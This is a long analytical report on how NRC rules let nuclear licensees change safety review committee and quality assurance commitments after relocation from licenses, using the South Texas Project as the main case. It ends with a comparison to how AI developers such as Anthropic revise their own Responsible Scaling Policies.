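### The NRC's question about the committees

In its third question, the NRC noted that it had let licensees move the details of safety review committees, audits and technical reviews out of the license and into their quality assurance programs because 50.54(a) already controlled changes to those programs. It asked whether it would be appropriate for licensees to submit changes to these activities in advance only if the changes raised an unreviewed safety question, and what kind of change to a quality assurance program would raise one.

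The NRC also asked whether NEI's test would cancel the advantage of taking the rules out of the license. Under NEI's text, any change that raised an unreviewed safety question would have gone through the amendment procedure, with its opportunity for a hearing. The petition would therefore have restored a right to a hearing that was lost for committee changes when the rules left the license, but this would have had little practical effect because hardly any change to a committee could raise such a question.

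Finally, the NRC asked whether, if the petition succeeded, the review and audit rules should stay in the quality assurance program or move somewhere that would still let the agency review changes to them in advance. This was the most useful part of the question because it raised the possibility of giving licensees more freedom over the rest of the program without loosening the controls on independent review.

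NEI answered that the committee rules should remain in the program and come under 50.59 like the rest of it. It did not want different parts of one program to have different change rules, and it said licensees already used 50.59 routinely for changes to procedures and programs that did not involve equipment. In a separate comment, NEI argued that a special process for reviews and audits would make the regulations less coherent and cause confusion. Travers's summary of NEI's answer includes no example of a committee change that would raise an unreviewed safety question, or any response to the point about hearings.

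The argument about confusion was weak because licensees already had to apply different rules to different parts of the safety analysis report, as at Beaver Valley. They could have learned to recognize a short list of committee rules that needed closer control.

NRC staff nevertheless accepted the argument. Travers wrote that, given NEI's concern about complexity, the same criterion should apply to the whole quality assurance program. The staff did not accept 50.59 as that criterion, but they dropped the idea of controlling the committee rules separately. Any later loosening of 50.54(a) would therefore apply to the committee rules too, unless the new rule made an exception.

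### Why the NRC refused the test

An engineer can apply the 50.59 test to equipment with some confidence. If a licensee wants to replace a pump, for example, the engineer can estimate how often the new pump will fail or be out of service and compare the result with what the safety analysis assumed. The NRC explained that nobody could do the same for most changes to a quality assurance program. If a company gave a job to a different department or changed the training in its program, nobody could determine the effect on the availability of safety equipment "with any degree of certainty". The agency had no analytical technique for doing this and knew of no quantitative correlation between parts of a quality assurance program and equipment performance.

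NEI had submitted draft guidance to show how the test could work. The draft relied heavily on a 1989 industry guide that dealt mainly with equipment changes. The NRC was also concerned that the draft described certain quality assurance changes as administrative and unrelated to safety. A company that started from that assumption would largely settle the result before applying the test.

Another problem was that companies could have interpreted the proposal's wording differently. A change would raise an unreviewed safety question if the probability of an accident "may be increased". A cautious company might ask for approval to use a smaller quorum because it could not rule out an increase, while a less cautious one could go ahead, citing the lack of evidence that quorums affected accidents. Both would have followed the text, so NEI's promise of "little or no debate" about its meaning seems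 optimistic.

Travers warned that the test would let licensees make changes on their own that had significant adverse consequences, such as reducing the independence of quality assurance inspectors. The same concern applies to the offsite review boards, whose value depended on having enough members who did not run the plant. A company could remove that independence without changing any equipment.

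The lack of data also weakened the NRC's position. Travers conceded that nobody had measured how much individual quality controls contributed to safety, so an NRC reviewer could not calculate the effect of a smaller quorum any better than the company could. NEI could fairly ask why companies should pay for a review that rested on judgment.

The best argument for prior approval is that a judgment is more reliable when the person making it does not benefit from the change. A company that wants to save its executives' time has an interest in concluding that fewer meetings are just as safe. Prior approval requires someone outside the company to review the change before it takes effect, though it does not supply the missing data.

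The NRC had not always been so strict about 50.59. At Fermi 2, its staff had let the 50.59 test govern the onsite review organization's duty concerning reportable events, although the test suited that duty no better than it suited a committee's quorum.

The NRC had asked about using the effectiveness test that applied to security and emergency plans. NEI rejected the test, arguing that quality assurance, unlike those plans, affected the safety function of plant equipment. This argument was inconsistent with its petition, which depended on the claim that many quality assurance changes had little or no effect on safety. NRC staff found NEI's reasoning unclear, although they also opposed the test.

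### From a denial to a partial grant

NRC staff first planned to reject the petition. The NRC's *Letter to John C. Hoyle from William H. Rasin (NEI)* (2001), an index of the petition's papers filed under the title of its first item, lists a review of a denial in May 1997, a draft Federal Register notice of denial that December, and a further denial package in May 1998. By August 27, 1998, when the staff met NEI, they planned instead to quickly exempt some changes from approval and then work on a broader rule, according to the NRC's report on the meeting (1998). The titles in the index do not explain why the staff changed their plan.

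The staff agreed with NEI that the existing test was too strict. Travers wrote that the test had been an effective way to decide which changes needed approval, but was no longer appropriate because the NRC now understood better, from experience, which parts of quality assurance mattered most. The staff did not rank those parts, so it is hard to judge whether that understanding had improved or the staff were looking for a compromise.

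Meanwhile, the NRC kept approving relocations under the existing test, so companies that moved their committee rules between 1995 and early 1999 did not know which test would eventually apply.

At a public meeting in October 1998, the NRC staff presented six kinds of change for the first rule. According to *Summary of Meeting Held on October 15, 1998, with NEI* (Magruder, 1998), the industry was most interested in using approvals granted to other plants and in making organizational changes. The attendance list includes NRC staff, NEI, power companies and consultants, but no citizens' group.

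The NRC considered the rule noncontroversial and issued it in February 1999 as a direct final rule, which takes effect automatically unless the agency receives a significant adverse comment within a set period. The NRC received six comments, three from licensees, one from an industry group and two from anonymous sources. Only the first page of one anonymous letter reached the agency, without a name or return address. The writer apparently worried about companies relying on old safety evaluations. The NRC guessed at the objection, disagreed with it and decided it was not a significant adverse comment. The rule took effect on April 26, 1999.

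### The six changes and what they meant for committees

The new rule kept "reduction in commitment" as the general test and listed six changes that would no longer count as reductions. The licensee still had to comply with Appendix B and report the changes to the NRC afterwards.

| Change that no longer needed approval | Possible effect on a committee rule |
|---|---|
| Adopting a newer quality assurance standard that the NRC has approved | Could replace the committee provisions of an older standard |
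| Using an alternative or exception that the NRC approved in a safety evaluation, if the reasons for approval also apply to the licensee's plant | Could import a different committee arrangement from another plant |
| Replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make the function clear | Could update the list of members or the official to whom a committee reports |
| Using generic organization charts or descriptions | Could simplify the description of reporting lines |
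| Deleting text that duplicates a standard or NRC guide to which the licensee is committed | Could remove a committee rule from the program's text while the same rule in the standard still applies |
| Reorganizing, if people with quality assurance functions keep enough authority and independence | Could change where members come from or to whom they report |

The changes to titles and charts solved a problem at little risk. A company whose program named individual managers, as the South Texas license once had, could now describe each job without giving its title. The NRC required the job's function and its place in the organization to stay the same, unless the company met the conditions for a reorganization.

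A plant could change its committee much more by borrowing another plant's approval. At the October meeting, the staff said a borrowed approval could cover anything from a single alternative to a complete quality assurance program. If the NRC had let one plant replace its standing onsite committee with individual reviewers, a second plant might be able to do the same without asking. The staff expected companies to use approvals from 1996 or later, because earlier ones generally lacked a written evaluation. In August 1999, however, the NRC wrote that companies could rely on evaluations from as far back as a plant's original operating license.

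The NRC set two limits. First, a licensee had to adopt everything the original approval depended on. If the first plant could use individual reviewers only because full-time engineers also checked their work, the second plant would need such engineers too. Second, a licensee could not copy a change that another licensee had made on its own authority, because the NRC had never evaluated it. Otherwise, one licensee's generous reading of "reduction" could have spread through the industry without NRC review.

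Adopting a newer standard was less useful for committees because the NRC had not updated its guide to endorse the later editions of ANSI N18.7. A company could use a later edition only if the NRC had approved it elsewhere, such as in a safety evaluation for a particular plant.

Licensees deleting duplicate text had to compare N18.7 with their plant's own rules, which had already proved difficult at Fermi 2. The NRC told them to make sure that "identical provisions" existed elsewhere before they deleted anything. In 1996 an NRC reviewer had checked the comparison before the old text was removed, but under the 1999 rule the licensee did this alone. If a licensee deleted a limit on voting alternates because it wrongly believed N18.7 contained one, the NRC might discover the mistake only from a later report or inspection.

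The effect of the permission to reorganize is the hardest to predict. The NRC stressed independence between those who do work and those who verify it, particularly in auditing, inspection and procurement. It did not explain whether members of a safety review committee counted as people with quality assurance functions. A company could argue that they did and that its new committee was still independent enough. In October, the staff had listed guidance on judging adequate independence as an open issue.

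The list left out NEI's third example, changes in how often a company performs audits and reviews. Our licensee with two offsite committee meetings a year would therefore still need approval to hold only one, and the NRC would still have 60 days to object. The main exception would be a company that could adopt a yearly schedule from another plant's safety evaluation and show that the same reasons applied. On the frequency of audits and reviews, the subject that mattered most for committees, the final rule was much closer to the 1983 rule than to the petition.

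Besides the six changes, the rule exempted "administrative improvements and clarifications," the vague category that NRC staff had already allowed in practice. The NRC did not define the category.

### How much money was at stake

Besides its estimate of $1 million a year, NEI surveyed licensees about the cost of complying with 50.54(a) over five years. Their answers ranged from $3,000 to $45,000 per reactor per year, partly because they could not separate these costs from others. NEI extrapolated this range to $330,000 to $4.9 million a year for the whole industry, which implies about 110 reactors.

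The NRC expected only 10 to 25 percent of quality assurance changes to fall into its six categories. It took 10 percent of the low estimate and about 25 percent of the high one, and concluded that the rule would save the industry between $33,000 and $1.25 million a year, or about 330 to 12,500 hours of staff time at $100 an hour.

Travers also reports a figure that helps narrow this wide range. In one recent year, the NRC had received 45 requests to review proposed reductions, or about two for every five reactors. If those requests accounted for all of NEI's upper estimate, each would have cost about $109,000, or more than half a year of one person's work. That seems far too much for an average request, since the NRC approved many of them without contacting the licensee again. The lower estimate comes to about $7,300 per request, which seems more plausible.

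The NRC assumed that 18 percent of the requests, or about eight a year, would no longer be necessary. It estimated that paperwork made up 40 percent of the burden and calculated that each request took between 17 and 771 hours of paperwork. The upper figure is the result of arithmetic errors and should be about 625. The agency thought the high end was overstated and settled on 40 hours.

Eight requests at 40 hours each come to 320 hours of paperwork. If the paperwork was 40 percent of the work, the rule would save the entire industry 800 hours, or $80,000, a year, which is about $730 per reactor. On the same assumptions, all 45 requests cost about $450,000 a year, less than half of NEI's $1 million.

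These figures leave out the improvements that companies never proposed in order to avoid an argument. If NEI was right about that, the number of requests understates the problem, and the benefit of clearer rules could exceed the savings in paperwork. NEI also predicted that companies would spend the time they saved on more important safety work. The NRC replied that this was up to the companies and that no rule could require it.

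The small sums weaken the case for a looser test for changes to the committees' rules. A typical reactor's owner asked for a reduction less than once every two years, and only some of those requests would have concerned reviews or audits. The NRC could keep checking such changes in advance at little cost to the industry.

### The second rule that the NRC never wrote

The staff intended the six changes as immediate relief and planned a more ambitious rule to follow, which would have let licensees keep the existing test or adopt a new one. Under the new test, as Travers described it, a licensee could make any change without approval if it concluded that the revised program would satisfy Appendix B, comply with other relevant regulations and "continue to implement any operational safety functions (such as safety review committees)" that had moved into the program from the technical specifications.

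In return, the licensee would have had to monitor its quality assurance program more rigorously. It would have tracked adverse events caused by quality assurance failures, looked for trends and corrected the program when necessary. The staff hoped to use measures that the American Society of Quality was studying, along with the equipment monitoring that another NRC rule already required.

The condition about relocated functions would have explicitly protected the committees' function by regulation, which neither Appendix B nor 50.54(a) did. A company could not have used the new test to abolish independent review. But the condition did not cover quorums, membership or meeting intervals. A committee that met once a year instead of twice would still have been performing its function, so our licensee could probably have made that change on its own. A company might also have replaced the committee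 with individual reviewers and claimed that the function continued. The second rule would therefore have protected independent review more explicitly, but given less protection to the detailed rules for carrying it out.

The monitoring requirement would not have made up for this loss. A company can count events after they happen and trace some of them to poor inspections or training, but it is much harder to tell which ones an extra committee meeting would have prevented. Serious accidents are also too rare for one plant to learn much from its own record.

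Few people outside the NRC and the industry had much chance to consider the plan. Spessard explained that the voluntary option was left out of the first rule's draft notice so that comments would focus on the six changes and the rule could pass quickly. The published notice promised a second rulemaking with new criteria but did not mention committees or monitoring.

The staff planned to propose the second rule within a year of the commissioners' approval and finish it a year later. They estimated that the work would take about two full-time employees for two years, which the NRC had not budgeted for. The commissioners approved the plan in January 1999, and that August the NRC was still trying to develop a "performance-based option".

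The project ended after a workshop on June 7, 2000. In an August letter in the NRC's files, NEI's licensing director, Anthony Pietrangelo, wrote that the 1999 rule had been beneficial, that a separate rulemaking was unnecessary, and that NEI no longer needed to pursue 50.59 as a way to handle quality assurance changes. In another project, the NRC was already reconsidering the special requirements, including quality assurance, that applied to plant equipment according to its importance to safety. NEI preferred to wait for the results of the NRC's new plant oversight system before seeking further changes to 50.54(a).

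The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs; Withdrawal of Remaining Issues* (2000), published that December, recorded NEI's withdrawal of the rest of the petition and ended the second rulemaking. It reported that workshop participants had acknowledged a significant reduction in burden from the 1999 rule, which is a little surprising if the rule saved only about $730 per reactor. Perhaps companies valued certainty about titles and organization charts more than the NRC's calculation suggested, or perhaps the industry had decided to put its effort into reforms with larger savings.

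The notice did not mention the committees. The staff had planned to publish their formal response to the 1995 comments with the second rule, so they never gave their intended answer to the third question. The NRC did not add explicit protection for the committees' functions to the regulation, nor the looser test for changes to quorums and meeting schedules that would have come with it. Reductions in those commitments still needed NRC approval, and the company that operates South Texas was still applying that test in 2024.

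## What licensees did with the committee rules after relocation

Once a plant's committee rules were in its quality assurance program, the company could change them under 50.54(a), which included six exemptions the NRC had added in 1999. At the South Texas Project, the onsite committee's rules were almost the same in 2012 as they had been in the license. By then, a task for quality assurance staff had replaced the safety engineering group, and the quality assurance plan's rules on independent review no longer mentioned the offsite board.

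### The safety engineering group

In January 1997, Houston Lighting & Power, which then operated South Texas, submitted *Unit 1 and Unit 2 Technical Specification 6.2.3* (1997), asking the NRC to let it move the full text of the safety engineering group's rules from the license to the safety analysis report, which already had a shorter description of the group. The company called the change "administrative only" because the engineers' duties would stay the same. The offsite board reviewed and approved the proposal.

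Houston Lighting & Power's choice of the safety analysis report was odd, because a year earlier NRC staff had told Detroit Edison to put its group's rules in the quality assurance program instead. Houston Lighting & Power argued that 10 CFR 50.59 would control later changes, but that test would probably have let the company cut the number of engineers without NRC approval.

The group's work ended up in the quality assurance plan, but in a different form. By October 1998, STP Nuclear Operating Company had taken over the plant's operation. Its *Operations Quality Assurance Plan* (1998) then still made a vice president responsible for the group, and Chapter 16 was blank. By July 1999, the amended plan no longer mentioned the group in its chapter on the company's organization, and Chapter 16 covered "independent technical review".

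The new chapter kept most of the group's duties. Reviewers had to study NRC notices, industry advisories, event reports, experience at similar plants and how the units operated. They also had to look at operations, maintenance and equipment modifications, and check that people were doing the work correctly.

The chapter was much less definite about who would do this. It called for a degree and three years of nuclear experience, more than the license had required, but only for "several" reviewers, as quality managers determined. Reviewers "should" be independent of the work, its approval and plant management while reviewing, so they could hold other jobs the rest of the time. Their results went to managers and the offsite board "periodically" instead of every month.

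The company could defend this arrangement because its quality department already audited and inspected the plant, and a separate group may have repeated some of that work. However, Chapter 16 dropped the idea of a few engineers with no other duties. It also gave an inspector little to check. If the company halved the number of reviewers, an inspector would find it hard to show that it had broken the rule.

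It is unclear which change rule the company applied. Chapter 16 took effect on July 5, 1999, ten weeks after the NRC's six exemptions, and the company may have used the one that covered reorganizations. If the license text had already moved to the safety analysis report, the company might instead have dropped the group under 50.59 and then added Chapter 16 to the quality assurance plan. In that case, someone comparing the 1998 and 1999 plans would see only a new chapter with new commitments, and would need the old license to see what the plant had lost.

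### The onsite committee

The committee rules moved later. The quality assurance plan had 18 chapters in October 1998 and had gained a nineteenth, on administrative controls, by February 2006. STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Submittal of Revised Operations Quality Assurance Plan* (2012) includes this chapter in full and describes its contents as "previously documented in the Technical Specifications". The company would have needed a license amendment to remove the rules from the license, so the NRC would have reviewed the move and given public notice.

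The table compares the rules in the 1989 license with those in the 2012 plan.

| Rule | Onsite committee, 1989 | Onsite committee, 2012 | Offsite review, 1989 | Offsite review, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six managers, listed by job title | Six senior people, one from each of six disciplines | A board of five named executives, plus any others appointed | No board; "appropriate organizational units" and a Senior Management Team |
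| Quorum | Chair and three others; no more than two voting alternates | Same | Chair and a majority of members, with only a minority responsible for running the unit | None |
| Minimum meetings | Monthly | Monthly | Every six months after a unit's first year | None |
| Scope | Sixteen kinds of business | Sixteen, now including some groundwater contamination | Thirteen fields | Thirteen fields |
| People from outside the company | None required | None required | Consultants if the chair wanted them | Consultants in any field where the company lacks expertise |

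The only large difference in the onsite committee's rules is the change from job titles to disciplines, which the NRC had approved by 1992, while the rules were still in the license. As the NRC had hoped, copying the text preserved even small provisions, such as the bar on a quality assurance member serving as chair and the 24-hour notice of disagreements with the plant manager.

The company also kept the committee's list of subjects up to date. The committee now reviews groundwater contamination serious enough for the company to notify people outside the plant. The NRC had since dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", so the committee now decides whether a plant change may need prior NRC approval under 50.59.

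It is less clear why the committee's rules lasted. The company would have needed the NRC's approval to hold fewer meetings, which may have discouraged it from trying. Or the plant's managers may have found monthly meetings useful. The 1992 rewrite had also removed the job titles, which were the part most likely to go out of date.

The chapter contains a wrong cross-reference that nobody had fixed by 2012. It requires the people who review procedures and modifications under sections 5.3.1.1 to 5.3.1.3 to be members of plant management, but those sections do not exist. The reviews are in section 5.3.2. The intention is clear enough, but the text is binding under 50.54(a), so the error could complicate enforcement.

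### The offsite board

The offsite board outlasted the safety engineering group. It still advised the chief executive in July 1999, and it later reviewed and approved a proposed amendment, according to the request submitted to the NRC in about 2001. By 2012 the plan assigned independent review to "appropriate organizational units", which sent their reports to the chief executive and a Senior Management Team. This team also reviewed audit reports and advised the chief executive on the subjects the units covered.

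Like the board, the units had to cover thirteen fields, and they reviewed much the same subjects. The company now had to use consultants if it lacked the necessary expertise.

The plan no longer guaranteed a meeting of senior executives, and it set no limit on how many members of the Senior Management Team could have operating responsibilities. A year later, it let the chief executive choose the team's members from senior management. The team could therefore consist largely of the people whose decisions the reviewers were examining.

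This arrangement may still have met the industry standard, N18.7. The company committed to sections 4.3, 4.3.1, 4.3.3 and 4.3.4 but left out 4.3.2, which covers standing committees. The standard also lets an organizational unit do independent reviews, and the NRC's 1992 model specifications offered the same choice. A company that compared its new text only with N18.7 might therefore have seen no reduction.

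If the program the NRC had accepted included the board's quorum and six-month interval, deleting them would have been a reduction under 50.54(a) unless one of the 1999 exemptions applied, such as the one for approvals given to other plants.

The company may instead have replaced the board when the rules left the license. The NRC would then have approved the new arrangement under the stricter amendment process, and the public would have had a chance to object. If the company replaced the board later, it used the flexibility that relocation had given it, with or without the NRC's approval. The timing matters a good deal for judging relocation, but Chapter 19 does not show which happened, and the company revised the chapter three times between February 2006 and February 2012.

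Oversight did not necessarily get worse. Staff in organizational units can read safety evaluations as they arrive, while a board that meets twice a year may have to get through hundreds of pages in a day or two. By 2013 the quality assurance manager, who administered the units' reviews, could stop work, a power the 1989 license did not give the offsite board. The manager also had direct access to the company's board of directors.

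The old board also had the advantage of bringing several senior people together to question the plant's decisions, on a schedule that a busy chief executive could not easily postpone. A group of executives may also be more willing than a single reviewer to tell the plant manager that a decision was wrong. Holtec's Palisades plant still has a Nuclear Safety Review Board, so not every company gave up this kind of oversight after relocation.

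### Changes the company made on its own

STP Nuclear Operating Company changed its quality assurance plan often, usually without prior approval. When it submitted the 2012 version, it reported that three sets of changes since October 2010 had affected ten of the nineteen chapters, including those on independent technical review and the committees. It had concluded that none of the changes reduced a commitment. South Texas Project's *Operations Quality Assurance Plan* (2008), as amended in April 2009, had already updated executives' titles in the same two chapters, also on the basis that this did not reduce a commitment.

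The plan also had a stricter reporting rule than 50.54(a). The company promised to notify the NRC of changes that affected only the organization within 30 days, instead of waiting for its next periodic update.

One of these changes shows why a reorganization is hard to classify. In November 2013, STP Nuclear Operating Company put its vice president for corporate services in charge of independent technical review, previously the chief nuclear officer's responsibility, and of the nuclear oversight department, which includes quality assurance and had been under the senior vice president for operations (*Submittal of Operations Quality Assurance Plan Change QA-080*, 2013). The company wrote in its cover letter that the change reflected an "organizational realignment" and therefore did not reduce a commitment.

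That reasoning was incomplete because the letter did not discuss whether quality assurance staff would keep enough authority and independence, which the 1999 exemption for reorganizations requires.

The change was probably an improvement, though, because the reviewers no longer reported to the executive in charge of operations. It was also better than the 1999 arrangement, in which one vice president was responsible for both independent technical review and design engineering. The new arrangement still had a possible conflict, since the vice president for corporate services was responsible for projects, including outage management. Companies lose money while a reactor is shut down, so this executive had reason to want work finished quickly.

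At STP Nuclear Operating Company, responsibility for independent technical review passed through at least three executive positions between 1999 and 2013. In 2016 the company changed the quality manager's title in several chapters of its quality assurance plan, a change that *Submittal of Operations Quality Assurance Plan Change QA-084* (2016) describes as strictly administrative. Relocation made these updates much easier, because each would have required a license amendment if the details had still been in the license. The public would probably have gained little from notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the quality manager's new title.

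The NRC read at least some of STP Nuclear Operating Company's reports. In 2007 the company adopted an arrangement for calibration laboratories that the NRC had approved for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. NRC staff raised questions about the wording in a telephone call on April 19. Eleven days later, the company's *Submittal of Operations Quality Assurance Plan Change QA-065* (2007) specified more narrowly which organizations could accredit the laboratories. The company treated this as a clarification that needed no approval.

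A company could adopt another plant's committee arrangement in the same way, although this change did not involve committees. The NRC's comments led to a quick correction without a formal proceeding. If the change had weakened a quorum rule, however, the committee might have met under the weaker rule before the call.

STP Nuclear Operating Company classified at least one change as a reduction and requested approval for it in April 2024. The change concerned which defects the company must correct. Its *Description and Justification of Proposed OQAP Change QA-093* proposed departing from part of a 1983 quality standard and using definitions from newer industry guidance.

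Changes that licensees made on their own are weak evidence of what the NRC would have refused. The agency does not have to respond when a licensee reports a change that the licensee does not consider a reduction, so a lack of response does not mean the NRC approved it. One plant's history also cannot show how often the NRC rejected proposals elsewhere to merge or abolish committees, or how often it cited licensees for weakening them without permission.

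### One program for many plants

A company with several plants can use one quality assurance program for all of them. Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, has one for its fleet. It also wrote a separate program for restoring the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island, which had shut down permanently before the company decided to restart it.

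Constellation's *Restoration Quality Assurance Program* (2024) explains that the company based it on Revision 94 of the fleet program, the version in use just before the plant was permanently defueled. The NRC had approved the fleet program, and the company had then modified it under 50.54(a)(3). For the restoration program, the company removed material about other plants, added the fleet program's later changes, and tried to remove exceptions that were no longer necessary.

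The 94 revisions show how often the company changed the program, not how much, and some may have corrected only a title or a typing error. Even so, they make the program's history difficult to follow. The company has to compare each change only with the current program, so several small changes that each seem harmless could have a large combined effect without any of them needing approval.

With a common program, staff who move between plants can follow the same rules, and the company can correct a mistake everywhere at once. Constellation's restoration program also allows for minor differences between the job titles in the text and those that people use, which avoids the problem Duquesne Light had at Beaver Valley. But if a company weakens a committee rule in a common program, it weakens the rule at every plant. Under separate licenses, it would have needed an amendment to each, giving NRC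 staff several chances to notice the problem.

### Inspection after 2000

The NRC changed its inspections at about the same time as it loosened the rule on quality assurance changes. Before 2000, inspectors used Procedure 40500 to assess how well a company found and corrected its own problems. The procedure also covered the work of the company's safety review committees. In April 2000 the agency introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which concentrates on the inspection findings that matter most to risk. The corresponding procedure, 71152, focuses on the company's corrective action program, its system for recording and fixing problems.

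This change makes sense for most purposes. A corrective action program handles thousands of problems a year, and an inspector can trace a broken valve from the first report to the repair. It is much harder to judge whether a committee asked good questions. The new system also uses performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, but none measures how well a review committee works.

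As a result, weak committees may attract less attention than before. If a committee met without a quorum, an inspector would have trouble showing that this made an accident more likely. NEI and the NRC had similar trouble measuring the value of quality assurance in the 1990s. The violation would probably receive a low rating unless the committee had also missed a serious equipment problem. Inspectors can still examine committee minutes, but they have less reason to start there.

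The overlap between these reforms makes it very hard to isolate the effect of relocation. South Texas changed its operator, its safety engineering group and its offsite board within about fifteen years, while the NRC revised 50.59, 50.54(a) and its inspection system. By 2007 the agency had also exempted the plant from some quality assurance requirements for less important equipment. No matching group of plants kept its committee rules in the license while everything else stayed the same, so nobody could have confidently attributed a change in South Texas's safety to relocation. Linking relocation to the severe corrosion discovered at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002 would take separate evidence about that plant's committees and rules.

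### The rules for existing and new reactors

For plants that had moved their committee rules, the main safeguard was still the test for reductions in commitment, with the 1999 exemptions. The exemption for newer standards became more useful in 2013, when the NRC endorsed a newer edition of the industry standard on administrative controls, ANSI/ANS-3.2-2012, in the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.33. A company still committed to the 1976 edition, as South Texas was in 2012, could then consider replacing its independent review provisions with those of the 2012 edition.

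The new edition put more emphasis on the people doing the work. According to the American Nuclear Society, it is based on the idea that each person is responsible for the quality of their own work, and that a separate quality organization is not solely responsible. This is sensible because review alone cannot fix poor work, but an organization could use the idea to justify fewer independent checks. The society reaffirmed the standard in 2017 and warned users that some documents cited in it might be out of date.

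For new reactors, NRC staff use a separate chapter of the Standard Review Plan, *Quality Assurance Program Description* (2015). It divides an applicant's program into 22 areas, including organization, audits and training. The person who runs the quality assurance program at the site must have no other duties, a requirement based on reasoning similar to that behind the safety engineering groups. Applicants may propose different methods, but they must identify the differences and explain why their approach is acceptable. A company with a combined license, which covers construction and operation, must have the operating part of its program working 30 days before it plans to load fuel.

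The chapter also makes past approvals easier to reuse. It includes alternatives that NRC staff first accepted for particular applicants or licensees and later decided were suitable more generally, and it identifies the safety evaluation behind each one. Once one company has justified an exception, others can use it as an ordinary option, which saves time and treats companies consistently. However, a poorly reasoned approval could also affect reactors that had not been planned when the staff wrote it, so the original evaluation needs to explain clearly which conditions made the exception acceptable.

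The rules may change again. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations. The NRC responded with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which describes a "wholesale revision". The proposal covers several parts of the regulations, including Part 50, which contains 50.54(a) and Appendix B, and Part 53, a newer licensing system intended for many kinds of reactor.

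If the NRC loosened 50.54(a), the change would affect every relocated committee rule at once, as NEI's 1995 proposal would have. But a proposal to amend Part 50 may not change 50.54(a), which is only one paragraph of a very long set of rules.

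## How AI developers revise their own safety frameworks

Nuclear licensees follow an NRC rule when they change their quality assurance programs, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly write their own rules for changing their frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks are published policies on which model capabilities would be dangerous, which safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Both companies have since weakened or dropped some of their original commitments without needing a regulator's approval.

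### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) eight times. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. The company must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect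 and record what changed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic's post about the October 2024 version, quotes almost the same approval clause, so the procedure has been stable even though the commitments have changed a great deal.

This procedure is stricter than 50.54(a) in one way, because even a small change has to go to the board. But it includes no test that a change must pass, and the board can approve a weaker commitment as freely as a stronger one.

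Anthropic needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust for the outside experts who review its risk reports. If the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models' risks with those of other developers' models, both the trust and the board must approve the report. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy, including a change that would remove these powers. The trust's main protection against such a change is its role in choosing directors.

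The table lists the main changes in each revision. Most entries come from Anthropic's change log, but Anthropic describes version 3.0 there only as a comprehensive rewrite, so that row is based on the introduction to the current policy.

| Version | Stricter or new | Looser or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that could greatly advance AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Longer intervals between evaluations; fewer fixed testing methods |
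| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | A commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular reports on overall risk; published safety goals | The unconditional commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
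| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold | None that Anthropic considered significant |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust's powers over external review | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which could be stricter or looser in practice | Same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Public disclosure of each redaction in a risk report | Access to fully unredacted reports for all regular-clearance staff; a narrower AI research threshold |

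The 2024 revision followed a review of Anthropic's first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short, including finishing a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the deadline to six months, although a large enough jump in a model's effective computing power would still require new tests sooner. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their tests.

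That is a better reason than NRC staff gave for the longer audit intervals at Beaver Valley, because it came from experience with the old rule. But Anthropic itself decided that the four lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay could have justified a much smaller extension.

Readers need more than one document to find all the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company's web notes on version 2.1 describe minor updates, including a new commitment to reconsider all capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The change log in the policy itself adds that Anthropic had decided to drop its earlier commitment to define tests in advance. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* found a change that the log omits. The first policy aimed at "containment", which was meant to cover both a model escaping by itself and people stealing it, while version 2.0 covered only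 security. In May 2026, Anthropic's website had marked-up comparisons for most of the smaller revisions but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the people its security standard had to stop. Previously, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to the risk. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard, and relaxing a rule just before having to comply with it gives outsiders good reason to want an independent check.

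### The 2026 rewrite

The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company planned to do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Version 3.0 moved many of the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The May 2025 version had let the company deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

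Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had written that ruling out that its models had crossed one of the AI research thresholds was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The old commitment might therefore soon have restricted the company.

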